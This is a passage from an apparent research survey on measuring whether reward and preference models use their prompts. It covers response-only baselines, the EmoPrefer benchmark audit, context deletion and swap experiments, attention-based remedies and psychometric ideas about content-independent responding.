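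For example, in the terminal dataset with four beginners to every expert, beginners always prefer the tutorial and experts always prefer the one-liner. The best response-only baseline gives the tutorial a probability of 0.8 every time. Suppose the full model gives it 0.95 for beginners and 0.6 for experts.

| User | Share of examples | Probability of the right choice, responses only | With the user's description | Gain in bits |
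|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 80% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Expert | 20% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The log loss falls from 0.72 bits without the context to 0.32 bits with it, so the context adds about 0.40 bits of information. Accuracy is 80% either way, because the full model still picks the tutorial for experts. Comparing only accuracies would therefore have missed the context's contribution.

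Both models have to see the responses. A model that saw only the user's description could not predict which response came first, so its log loss would be 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. The responses alone supply 0.28 bits. Comparing a description-only model with a responses-only model would therefore suggest that the context makes predictions worse, although it adds 0.40 bits to what the responses supply.

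The last column of the table helps identify the examples in which the context matters. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) proposed a similar score for single examples, comparing a model that sees the input with one that sees nothing. Some of the lowest-scoring examples had wrong labels. In preference data, a negative gain means that the context moved the model away from the recorded choice. This could be because the label is wrong or because the annotator overlooked the context.

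Usable information includes only what the model can extract. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that encrypting a text destroys none of its information in the ordinary sense, but makes it nearly useless to a model that cannot decrypt it. A result of zero may therefore mean that the architecture cannot read the context. Overfitting can also distort the estimate. In their SNLI experiments, usable information had dropped to its lowest value after ten passes through the training data, while accuracy had declined only slightly, because the models assigned lower probability to the right labels well before they started choosing wrong ones. On a small dataset, the estimate can be negative, although the true quantity cannot, since a model can always ignore an input.

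### The EmoPrefer audit

EmoPrefer is a benchmark in which an annotator watches a video clip and picks the more accurate of two AI-written descriptions of the emotions in it. Predicting the annotator's choice should require the video. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does, using the second version of the dataset, which has 2,096 pairs, each labelled by one person. Excluding ties left 1,625 pairs, with descriptions written by seven models.

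Yang and colleagues compared fine-tuned judges of 7 billion parameters with logistic regressions that were given neither the video nor the text of the descriptions. The largest regression used 18 numbers, four describing the lengths of the two descriptions and 14 indicating which model had written each one. The scores below are weighted F1, a combination of precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100. When they shuffled the information about which model wrote each description, the regression that relied on it scored 47.3, which gives a realistic floor.

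| Predictor | All pairs (1,625) | Similar length (310) | Label contradicts the writers' win rates (552) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths only | 56.1 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| Writers only | 65.5 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
| Lengths and writers | 65.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |
| Text judge, fine-tuned | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Video judge, 12 frames and sound, fine-tuned | 66.8 | 65.3 | 27.5 |
| Video judge, 16 frames and sound, fine-tuned | 67.2 | 64.9 | 31.2 |
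| Video judge, not fine-tuned | 64.3 | 64.8 | 36.5 |

The text judge, which reads the descriptions but gets no video, is a strict response-only baseline. It scores within a point of the video judges. Of the 310 pairs of similar length, only the text judge was right on 38, and only the 12-frame video judge was right on 37. The comparison is imperfect because the two judges come from different base models, and 310 pairs may be too few to detect a small benefit from the video. But one would expect the video to make a large difference on a benchmark about emotions in videos.

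The regression could do so well because every pair contains descriptions from two different models, and annotators liked some models much more than others, with win rates ranging from 32% to 79%. A rule that always picks the description from the model with the higher win rate agrees with 66% of the labels. The judges are not given the models' names, but they could infer them from the writing style. A classifier based on word frequencies identified which model wrote a description 99.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

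The last column of the table covers the pairs in which the annotator preferred the description from the model with the lower win rate. The fine-tuned text judge chose the other description in 80% of these pairs, and the two fine-tuned video judges in the table did so in 73% and 69%. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a systematic bias towards style. That is plausible, but the column exaggerates the effect because it selects examples by their labels. Each pair had only one annotator, so some of those labels are probably mistakes, and a judge that used the video correctly would disagree with them too. A model that wins 79% of its comparisons may also simply describe emotions more accurately. The video judge without fine-tuning was not trained on the labels, yet it still chose the description from the model with the higher win rate in 64% of these pairs. This would fit either a shared preference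 for a certain style or a real difference in quality.

Yang and colleagues also tried to remove the cue. They trained a reward model with separate outputs for length, the writer's win rate and everything else, and penalized any correlation between the third output and the other two. On its own, the third output scored 50.5 in a text-only model and 46.2 in one that also received the video, so it had learned almost nothing about the labels. They acknowledge that the penalty may also have removed information about real differences in quality between writers.

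The audit therefore establishes a flaw in the benchmark, which is that a predictor can match the current scores without checking either description against the video. To fix this, Yang and colleagues recommend balancing the wins within each pairing of two models, matching lengths, using several annotators and reporting results separately for pairs that contradict the win rates. The first version of the dataset shows why the design matters. It has only two writers, and rules based on length and on the writer both score 79.7, so we cannot tell from the scores which cue matters.

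### Single features and shortened responses

Simple rules can show what a baseline has picked up, but a rule that barely predicts annotators' choices can still point to a harmful cue. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. In the training data they examined, jargon was a weaker cue than lists. When only one response contained jargon, annotators chose that response 54.4% of the time, so picking the response with jargon is barely better than a coin toss. Yet reward models trained on this data disagreed with most human judges in more than half of the test pairs that differed in jargon. They did so in only about 15% of the pairs that differed in list formatting, where both the models and people strongly favoured lists.

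Both responses in each test pair were rewrites, one with the feature amplified and one with it reduced again, so both carry any side effects of rewriting. Averaged over the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on extra pairs in which the rejected response had the feature amplified, disagreement fell to 32.5%, with almost no change in overall accuracy on RewardBench. Most of the improvement was in vagueness and jargon. For lists, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models had already matched people's preferences and the new data overcorrected them.

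Another option is to build a dataset on which the simple rule fails. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, did this for a benchmark of AI judges. Annotators had chosen the longer response in about 70% of the usable source comparisons, so the researchers kept equal numbers of pairs won by the longer response and by the shorter one. In their first attempt, annotators had been unanimous on 54% of the pairs in one group but only 16% in the other, so a judge that was good at close calls would have looked biased about length. The researchers fixed this by matching the two groups on how the votes had split. Always picking the longer response scores 50.8% on the final set.

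Baselines can also hide part of the response. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on only the first part of each response and tested them on RewardBench. The table shows percent accuracy for two training datasets.

| Part of each response kept | Skywork | RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|
| All | 75.85 | 65.96 |
| First 50% | 75.88 | 72.16 |
| First 40% | 76.35 | 69.71 |
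| First 33% | – | 62.44 |
| First 25% | 69.92 | – |

Qi and colleagues found that dropping the second half of every response did no harm, and on RLHFlow it helped. They conclude that most of the preference signal is near the start. This is little evidence about whether the models use the context, because they were still given the full prompt. In one example, the prompt asks whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, and the first sentence of each response contains the answer, so anyone who knows the question can judge the response from that sentence. The cut also removes the same proportion of both responses, so the longer one stays longer and a preference for length can survive. Testing for dependence on the prompt would require training on the shortened responses with and without it.

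### What a baseline result proves

A high baseline score proves that the labels are predictable without the context, but not that a model given the context ignored it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models do ignore it, using SNLI and a related dataset. On SNLI, their hypothesis-only model reached 70% and the full model 91%. They selected examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had got right, and edited the context by hand so that the correct label changed. For instance, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise set in a green field but follows from one set in the Sahara.

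If the full model had relied on the hypothesis alone, it would have kept its old answers. But it gave the new correct answer in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of label change in SNLI, and in only 42% for the sixth, from neutral to entailment. So the model had learned to use the premise even though the data often didn't require it, but Srikanth and Rudinger note that strong cues still overrode the premise in some examples.

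Training on flawed labels can also turn out much worse. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied judges that have to find the step at which an AI agent's task went wrong. In one dataset of 311 runs, picking the last step with written reasoning gave the right answer 99.7% of the time, because of how the developers had inserted the errors. Judges fine-tuned on these labels scored almost 100%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the faulty step, the fine-tuned judges lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while judges without fine-tuning lost at most 9. Reward models also learn from their dataset's labels, so this is a worrying precedent, although few preference datasets are likely to contain such a perfect cue.

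A baseline and a full model can have the same accuracy but succeed on different examples. On another of Xu and Gao's datasets, a classifier that read one turn at a time and GPT-4.1, which read everything so far, each got 82 of 163 cases right, but only 36 of these were the same. Xu and Gao therefore recommend reporting the full model's accuracy on the examples that the baseline gets wrong. For GPT-4.1 this was 57%, slightly higher than its overall accuracy of 50%.

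A low baseline score also does not prove that the data is clean. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) constructs a version of SNLI in which the premise contains one code word and the hypothesis another. Neither word reveals the label alone, but the combination always does. A model that sees only half of the input cannot use the code words to predict the label, while a model that sees both halves can get every label right without understanding the sentences.

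The same could happen in preference data. Suppose the shorter response always wins when the prompt contains the word "quick", the longer one always wins when it contains "thorough", and both words are equally common. A response-only baseline that looks at length would score 50%. A full model could score 100% by checking which word the prompt contains and comparing lengths. It would be using only one word of the context, so it would have no basis for choosing when a user asked for brevity in other words.

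Feng and colleagues found a natural example in SNLI. Adding only the last noun of the premise to a hypothesis-only model raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, solving 15% of the examples the baseline had missed. Given "camera", for instance, the model correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, apparently because people in captions that mention a camera tend to be smiling.

### From a cue in the data to its effect on a model

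A response-only baseline can therefore raise a suspicion about a model but cannot confirm it. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) divide the work of confirming it into three levels. They study guards, which are models that decide whether to block an AI agent's next action, but the same levels apply to preference models.

| Level | Test for a guard | Equivalent for a preference model | What a positive result supports |
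|---|---|---|---|
| Label predictability | A crude rule predicts the safety labels | A response-only baseline beats chance | The data contain a cue |
| Association | The guard blocks more often when the cue is present | The model tends to favour responses with the cue | The model's choices go along with the cue, for whatever reason |
| Paired edits | The guard's decision changes when only the cue changes | The reward gap changes when only the cue changes | The cue affects the model's choices |

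The way researchers split the data can greatly change a baseline's score. In one of the datasets, a rule that memorised the usual label for each software tool achieved an F1 score of 0.90. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested the rule on a subject area they had left out of training, the score dropped to 0.50. Similarly, leaving out one source of responses at a time from training, then testing on that source, would show whether a baseline for preference data relies on something general, such as length, or on the traits of particular models.

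Results at the other two levels varied greatly between guards. The cue was a tag that marks text from outside sources. Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 74% of safe actions with the tag in their history and 0.4% of those without it. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the difference was about 10 percentage points. But actions with and without the tag differed in other ways too, so the researchers took 64 actions and changed only the wording of the tag. They also included a version in which only the spacing changed, and queried each guard three times per version because its answers can vary.

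Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that the new wording lowered Haiku's blocking rate by 8.3 points, compared with 1.6 points for the change in spacing. All of the drop came from the safe actions, where the rate fell by 16.7 points. For Luna, the average change was zero. An association can therefore accompany a considerable effect in one model and no detectable effect in another. The edit only renamed the tag, so it does not measure the tag's whole influence. The new name also made it more explicit that the text was untrusted, and nobody independently checked that the correct decision stayed the same after the edit. This problem is harder with a preference model, because removing jargon from a response or shortening it can easily make it better or worse.

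By this standard, the evidence that EmoPrefer's judges rely on writing style reaches only the second level. Yang and colleagues swapped the writers' names given to their regression, which changed 45% of its decisions, but the judges never received those names. A paired test would involve rewriting a description in another model's style, keeping the emotions it mentions, and checking whether the judge's choice changes. A judge whose choice stayed the same might still not be using the video, and only changing the video could reveal that.

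## Deleting or swapping the prompt of a trained reward model

Researchers can test a trained reward model by having it score the same response again after changing the context. They can remove all or part of the context (context deletion) or replace it with another one (a context swap). Both methods test the model itself, unlike a response-only baseline, which tests the data.

A new prompt can lower the scores of two responses equally and leave the gap between them unchanged, so the outcome depends on whether researchers measure scores or gaps. With more than two responses, they can compare the whole ranking before and after the change, usually with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and about 0 if the new order is unrelated to the old one. They can also run a best-of-n test, which measures how often the highest-scoring of n responses is correct. Rankings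 and best-of-n choices depend only on gaps, so they can stay the same even when scores drop a lot.

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tried most of the possible prompt changes on the same responses. The table orders these changes roughly by how much of the original prompt they preserve, and gives suitable measures and controls.

| New context | Measures | What to expect if the model uses the context | Controls |
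|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Score, ranking | Almost no change | Rescoring the unchanged input; checking that the meaning is the same |
| Related task | Score, gap | A clear drop in scores | Paraphrases |
| Most similar other prompt | Score, gap | A drop in scores despite the shared words | Paraphrases and random prompts |
| Random prompt | Score, gap, best-of-n | A large drop in scores | Random prompts of the same length; a fixed reply in place of the response |
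| Generic instruction, such as "Please respond." | Gap, ranking, best-of-n | Choices based on general quality and on what the response reveals about the question | Several different instructions |
| Empty prompt | Gap, ranking, best-of-n | The same | Unchanged formatting; deleting part of the response instead |

Rerunning an ordinary reward model on the same responses barely changes its scores. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski reran three models on different hardware and at higher numerical precision, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.9996 or more. Noise between runs matters more for AI judges that sample their ratings, so they averaged ten ratings per response for those judges.

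Paraphrases measure how much a score depends on wording alone, but only if they keep the meaning the same. In this case, a separate AI judge rated 90% of the paraphrases as preserving the task, and dropping the rest made almost no difference. Zhou and Li apply the same idea to preferences, adding two paraphrases of every prompt in their benchmark to check whether a model's ranking stays the same when the prompt is reworded.

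A formatting mistake can invalidate the test. Many reward models compute the score at a special marker that ends the sequence. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski left this marker out, one Skywork model's penalty for a random prompt shrank from 3.16 standard deviations to 0.51. Someone who forgot the marker might wrongly conclude that the model hardly uses its prompt.

### Mathematical solutions without their questions

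Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested reward models for mathematics in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. These models estimate the probability that a solution is correct, and they learn from solutions marked right or wrong rather than from preference pairs. The researchers sampled 32 solutions to each question, altered the input and measured how much each score changed.

Deleting the question changed the scores least. Pairing solutions with the wrong questions changed them more, and replacing the numbers in the question changed them most, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Deleting the question also changed the ranking of solutions less than pairing them with the wrong questions or deleting half of each solution did. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models mainly check whether a solution is coherent and that people have overstated the role of understanding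 the problem.

The table shows best-of-n results as the percentage of the time each reward model picked a correct solution from eight, averaged over four benchmarks. One Llama model was trained on labels for whole solutions and the other on labels for single steps.

| Reward model | No selection | Full input | Question deleted | Second half of solution deleted | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
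| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 64.2 | 65.2 |
| Skywork 7B | 64.4 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 64.3 | 64.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, whole solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, single steps | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 29.7 | 23.2 |

For the Llama models, deleting the question removes less than a third of the benefit of selection, while swapping in a wrong one removes all of it. Neither change would have an effect if the models ignored the question, so these models use a question when given one. The Skywork results suggest the same but are harder to interpret, because selection adds only about two points to begin with.

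The experiment with changed numbers also supports this reading. A correct solution to a problem about 12 boxes is normally wrong for the same problem with 17 boxes, so the model should lower its score. Xu and colleagues treat this sensitivity as a concern for consistency, but checking a solution against the numbers in the question is a large part of a mathematical reward model's purpose.

Deleting the question may have so little effect because the solution reveals it. For example, if a solution begins "There are 12 boxes with 8 pens each, so there are 12 × 8 = 96 pens," a reader can guess most of the question and check the arithmetic. But a judgement made this way would also accept correct arithmetic based on a misreading of the question. The deletion results show that the models can often judge solutions without the question, but they don't show how often the models would miss this kind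 of error when they have it.

In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a different task. They fine-tuned a language model to judge whether a formal program accurately translates a problem stated in words. They measured AUROC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen accurate translation above a randomly chosen faulty one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. AUROC was 0.960 with the right problem, 0.781 with no problem and 0.532 with a wrong one.

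The programs alone therefore contain many clues to their own accuracy, but the model doesn't rely only on these clues when it is given the wrong problem. Almost any program is a bad translation of an unrelated problem, so a model that compares the two has little basis for scoring one program above another. Deletion shows how much a model can do with what remains, but a swap also adds conflicting information, so the two results need separate interpretations.

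### Deleting most of a conversation

Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known deletion result for preference data in *Lost in the Context*. They trained a Llama 3.1 8B reward model on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. They then deleted more and more of each conversation, starting at the beginning, and measured how often the model still preferred the chosen reply.

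| Context deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.9% |
| 90% | 68.5% |
| 97% | 61.8% |

The model kept 84% of its advantage over guessing when 90% of the context was removed. Dou and colleagues infer that it has learned a shortcut and relies mostly on the response.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because deletion began at the start of the context and the user's latest request is usually at the end. In a conversation of 300 tokens, the last 10% is 30 tokens, which is enough for a typical question, while the last 3% is only nine. Deleting the first 90% of the context lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, and deleting the next 7% lowered it by another 6.6.

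Dou and colleagues also split longer conversations into tenths and had GPT-4o label which tenths were relevant to judging the replies. Relevant passages were most common at the end. So the experiment shows that the model's accuracy depends little on earlier turns, but it is much weaker evidence about the prompt as a whole. It also doesn't show whether the model fails to use the earlier turns or the annotators' choices rarely depended on them. In the second case, even a perfect model would lose little accuracy without those turns.

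Scores can also change without affecting accuracy. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored the final responses of 163 longer conversations with only the last user message as context. Across the 17 models they tested, the scores moved by an average of 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations. Paraphrasing moved them by only 0.12 to 0.23 in the models where they measured it. Earlier turns therefore affect the scores considerably, although these figures do not show whether they affect which of two responses scores higher.

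Two edited conversations in *Lost in the Context* show what can go wrong. In the first, a user asks for tips on switching to a plant-based diet, and a response about meal planning scores 3.06. After an edit, the user asks how to reduce their environmental impact. The same response now misses the point, but its score falls only to 2.91.

In the second case, a user says they need a laptop for work and browsing, then asks for laptops for office work, and the response recommends three gaming laptops. When the researchers change the final message to a request for "a few more laptops", the response's score rises from 1.52 to 2.36, even though the user's needs are still stated earlier in the conversation. A model that gives too much weight to the last message would be expected to do this. But the researchers chose and edited these cases by hand, and each case scores only one response. That score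 can change with the context even when the model's preference between responses does not.

### What attention weights can show

Dou and colleagues also looked for an explanation inside the model. In a transformer, the architecture these language models use, each token receives information from earlier tokens, and attention weights determine how much comes from each. The reward model computes its score at the last token, so they measured how that token's attention weights were distributed.

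Most of the model's attention goes to special markers. The marker that opens the sequence gets 33% to 49%, depending on the layer, and the marker between the context and the response gets 27% to 40%. Dou and colleagues divided the context into five segments and conclude that it gets too little attention, since each segment gets at most 7%. However, the five segments together get 5% to 22%, while the response gets 6% to 20%. In most layers the context gets at least as much attention as the response, though the context may be much longer.

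Even an accurate measurement of attention would not show how much the context influences the score, partly because information from the context can reach the last token indirectly. Response tokens can attend to the context in an early layer, and the last token can then attend to those response tokens in a later one. The marker between the context and the response comes after the entire context and can hold a summary of it, so attention to the marker may also pass on information from the context.

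A token with a large attention weight can also have little effect, because its contribution depends on the content it passes on as well as on its weight. The opening marker gets more attention than any other part of the input, but it comes before everything else, so it cannot carry any information about the conversation. In the reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested, removing this marker changed the penalty for a random prompt by at most 0.12 standard deviations. The attention was measured in different models, but the comparison suggests that attention to the marker is a poor guide to what determines the score.

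Dou and colleagues report that the model attends more to the context when it judges a pair correctly. Their published breakdown adds up to 100% within the context, so it shows how attention is spread over parts of the conversation but not how much the context gets in total. The finding is also a correlation. Some pairs may be easier to judge, and the model may attend to them differently for that reason.

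Their remedy, AttnRM, trains attention directly. GPT-4o first picks out the segments of the context that matter for judging the two responses. Let $Z(x,y)$ be the average attention score that the last token gives to the tokens in these segments, and let $J(x,y)$ measure how unevenly the scores are spread over them. The new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AttnRM}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} - \frac{\lambda_1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Z(x,y_w) + Z(x,y_l)\big] + \frac{\lambda_2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[J(x,y_w) + J(x,y_l)\big]$$

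The second term rewards attention to the relevant segments. The third keeps the model from satisfying the second by concentrating its attention on a few tokens. The researchers set $\lambda_1$ to 0.5 and $\lambda_2$ to 0.2.

AttnRM raised average accuracy on four unfamiliar test sets from 58.8% to 60.7%. The researchers also trained policies with each reward model and had GPT-4o compare their responses to 100 prompts per task. The AttnRM policy won 38% and lost 22% of comparisons on helpfulness, and won 62% and lost 29% on summarisation. The larger advantage on summarisation makes sense if the method works as intended, because judging a summary requires the original text. In the edited conversation about diet, AttnRM's score fell from 2.89 to 1.57, whereas the standard model's score had barely changed.

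Selecting the relevant segments seems to matter. Excluding ties, AttnRM won 57.5% of comparisons on familiar prompts when it trained attention to the whole context, and 63.8% when GPT-4o selected the segments. GPT-4o also judged the comparisons, which could have biased the results toward its own selections, but AttnRM still won 62.6% when a small Llama model selected the segments. The results are good evidence that AttnRM is useful, but weaker evidence that low attention caused the original problem, because GPT-4o's labels also give the model new information about what matters in each conversation.

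### Scores under the wrong prompt

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski give the most complete account of how scores change when the prompt is swapped. They used the 519 prompts in the validation set of HelpSteer2, a public dataset of human ratings, and the two responses to each prompt. Six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained on comparisons and three on ratings, scored every response under its own prompt and under several others.

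The table shows the average drop in score, in standard deviations of the original scores. The paraphrase column instead shows the average size of the change in either direction.

| Reward model | Trained on | Random prompt | Random, same length | Most similar prompt | Related task | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B | Comparisons | 3.16 | 3.14 | 3.04 | 2.16 | 0.18 |
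| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | Comparisons | 3.60 | 3.62 | 3.31 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Comparisons | 1.09 | 1.06 | 1.16 | 1.08 | 0.14 |
| ArmoRM 8B | Ratings | 3.65 | 3.65 | 3.16 | 1.90 | 0.17 |
| URM 8B | Ratings | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.12 | 2.16 | 0.20 |
| DPA Mistral 7B | Ratings | 3.37 | 3.35 | 2.93 | 1.77 | 0.12 |

A response scored higher under its own prompt than under any of four random prompts in 88% to 99% of cases, compared with 20% by chance. Matching the length of the prompts made no difference. The most similar prompts, found by comparing text embeddings, were almost as bad as random ones, but in a set of 519 prompts even the closest may be about something quite different.

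The related tasks are a harder test because an AI model wrote them to be close to the original prompt but ask for something else. Scores still dropped by 1.08 to 2.55 standard deviations, many times the effect of a paraphrase. In another test, on single-turn prompts, the drop was only 0.70 to 1.29 when the new prompt asked part of the original question. This seems reasonable, since a response to the full question usually answers the part too.

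Tulu 3 stands out because replacing the prompt with an unrelated one lowers a response's reward no more than replacing it with a related task. It also scored only 51% on the section of the RewardBench 2 benchmark that tests whether a model favours on-topic answers, while the other five models scored 73% to 97%.

A wrong prompt could lower scores because the model gives low scores to everything under that prompt. To test this, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every response with the same stock reply, which thanks the user for the question and promises to help. This reply scored higher under the original prompt than under random ones no more often than chance. The drop under random prompts therefore comes from the mismatch between the prompt and the response. But for two models, the reply still scored higher under the original prompt than under related tasks unusually often, so part of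 the drop those models showed with related tasks may come from the prompts themselves.

The researchers also measured what share of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. For the human ratings on HelpSteer2, this share was about zero (−0.01), meaning that average ratings barely differed from prompt to prompt. For the six models it was 0.34 to 0.64. When every prompt was replaced with the same generic instruction, the share was still 0.44 to 0.59, which suggests that the models did not get this pattern from the prompts. The share was similarly stable for two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5.

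The prompt does affect these averages. Responses to the same prompt resemble one another in subject and length, so their scores can cluster even without the prompt, but the clusters with the highest scores can change when it is removed or replaced. For the Skywork Llama model, replacing the prompts with a generic instruction hardly changed the amount of clustering, but the prompts' average scores under that instruction correlated at only 0.13 with their averages under the original text.

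In HelpSteer, an older dataset, human ratings do differ between prompts, with a share of 0.26. The models' average scores correlated with the average human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58 when the models saw the original prompts, but at −0.03 to 0.15 when they saw the generic instruction. The models therefore needed the original prompts to recognise which prompts had received better responses. People rated each response only with the right prompt, so their ratings give no reference value for how far a score should drop under a wrong one.

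### Why a score can drop while the gap survives

These large drops seem to conflict with the finding by Mao and colleagues that a strong reward model's gaps stayed centred near their original values under random prompts. The decomposition of a score into a context effect $a$, a response effect $b$ and an interaction $c$ helps to reconcile them. When the context changes from $x$ to $x'$, the score of a response drops by

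$$r(x,y) - r(x',y) = \big[a(x) - a(x')\big] + \big[c(x,y) - c(x',y)\big]$$

The first bracket is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the gap between their scores. The second can cancel too. Suppose a model adds 3 points to any response on the same subject as the prompt. Both responses to a question normally get this bonus, and both lose it under an unrelated prompt. Each score then depends on how well the response fits the prompt, but that fit doesn't affect which response scores higher.

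Pairwise training does not determine the size of such a bonus, or of the context effect. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that the shift can also depend on what the responses to a prompt have in common. If every response in the data is on topic, a bonus of 3 fits the comparisons as well as a bonus of 0. Only comparisons between on-topic and off-topic responses would constrain the bonus. The drop in a trained model's score may therefore come more from the pretrained language model than from the preference data.

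Training on ratings constrains the level of the scores. To test how much this matters, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned small Qwen3 models on the same HelpSteer2 data with different methods. Under random prompts, the scores of 1.7-billion-parameter models trained to predict ratings fell by 2.75 standard deviations, compared with 2.00 for those trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, but the two kinds of model ordered pairs correctly about equally often (74% and 75%). A third method, which learned only the difference between two ratings and so left the level free, gave a drop of 2.38. Knowing whether the loss leaves the level free is therefore not enough to predict the size of the drop.

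Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, separated the two kinds of change for prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. A Skywork reward model scored the same response higher under the white and male versions. About 0.24 of this shift was the same for all responses, so it cancels when the model compares responses to one prompt. Another 0.09 in one comparison and 0.15 in the other applied only to responses that a model had written for that version of the prompt. This part changes the gaps between responses' scores, so a policy trained on them can learn to treat the two groups differently. A preference that depends on race or gender is a fault when they are irrelevant to the request.

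Measuring how much of a preference remains under a wrong prompt requires comparing responses to the same prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how closely differences in score follow differences in human ratings. A slope of 0.40 means that a response rated one standard deviation higher than another tends to score 0.40 standard deviations higher.

| Reward model | HelpSteer2, own prompt | HelpSteer2, generic | HelpSteer2, random | HelpSteer, own prompt | HelpSteer, random |
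|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.39 | −0.15 |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.34 | −0.22 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| URM 8B | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.41 | −0.17 |
| DPA Mistral 7B | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

On HelpSteer2, Tulu 3 kept about three quarters of its slope under random prompts, while the other five models kept between an eighth and a third. DPA Mistral shows most clearly that a random prompt can affect scores and gaps differently. On HelpSteer, a random prompt lowered its scores by 3.57 standard deviations, but the model kept nearly half of its slope.

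Three of the slopes on HelpSteer turned negative, so these models tended to prefer the response that people had rated lower. This is possibly because a helpful response closely addresses its own question and looks especially out of place with a different one, while a vague, unhelpful response might fit almost any question.

For most of these models, agreement with human ratings depends heavily on the prompt. This doesn't contradict Mao and colleagues' result, because they tested a different model on data it had been trained on, where it may have memorised which responses won. The slopes also measure only the part of a gap that follows human ratings. If length had little to do with the ratings, a model could have a fixed preference for longer responses that was unchanged by a swap, and the slope would still be near zero.

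Random prompts are also a limited test of preferences, because there is often no right choice between two off-topic responses. Using a context that should reverse the preference avoids this problem.

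## Psychometric methods for answers that ignore the question

People can complete a questionnaire without reading it, and their answers can still describe a plausible personality. Psychologists have studied this problem since at least the 1940s, and one of their main tools is a pair of items to which an attentive person should give opposite answers. The same logic applies to a reward model that scores two fixed responses under two contexts, where the contexts correspond to the items and the responses to the answer options.

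Content-independent responding means answering by habit or format rather than by what the items say. Some people tend to agree with any statement, which is called acquiescence. Others pick options more or less at random or give the same answer all the way down the page. The usual cause is carelessness, which *Dealing with Careless Responding in Survey Data* (Ward and Meade, 2023) describes as a failure to read the items or to pay enough attention to them. *Careless Response Processes are Heterogeneous* (Denison and Wiernik, 2022) points out that carelessness can make answers either too consistent or too inconsistent, so an index that catches one kind of careless responding may miss the other.

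Faking differs from ignoring the question because it depends on the content. A job applicant who claims never to lose their temper has to read the item to know which answer looks good. Psychologists therefore look for faking with different items, which let people claim virtues almost nobody has or deny faults almost everybody has. A language model trained to present itself as agreeable might likewise describe itself falsely while taking every item into account.

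### Response sets and balanced keys

In 1946, the psychologist Lee Cronbach named these habits response sets. Messick's encyclopedia article *Response Sets* describes a response set as a habit or temporary disposition that makes people answer differently than they would if the same content came in another form. Form includes the wording, the answer options and the instructions. Response sets include acquiescence, guessing when in doubt, preferring the middle option and preferring the extremes.

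Messick notes that acquiescence operates mainly when people are unsure of the answer, which distorts scores on true-false exams. Suppose one student knows 60% of the answers, another knows 80%, and both tick "true" whenever they are unsure. Both score 100% on the true items, so these items don't distinguish them. On the false items, they score 60% and 80%. If they had guessed at random, they would have averaged 80% and 90% on both kinds.

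Balanced keying reverse-keys half the items in a questionnaire, so that a habit of giving every item the same answer doesn't raise or lower the total score. In a questionnaire that measures how much people worry, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed, because agreement indicates more worry, and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed, because agreement indicates less. Before averaging, the scorer flips the answers to the reverse-keyed items, so that a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes a 2. Someone who answers 4 to everything gets an average of 3 if half the items are reverse-keyed, and 4 if none are. An attentive person who worries a moderate amount also scores 3, so detecting the habit requires looking at the two kinds of item separately.

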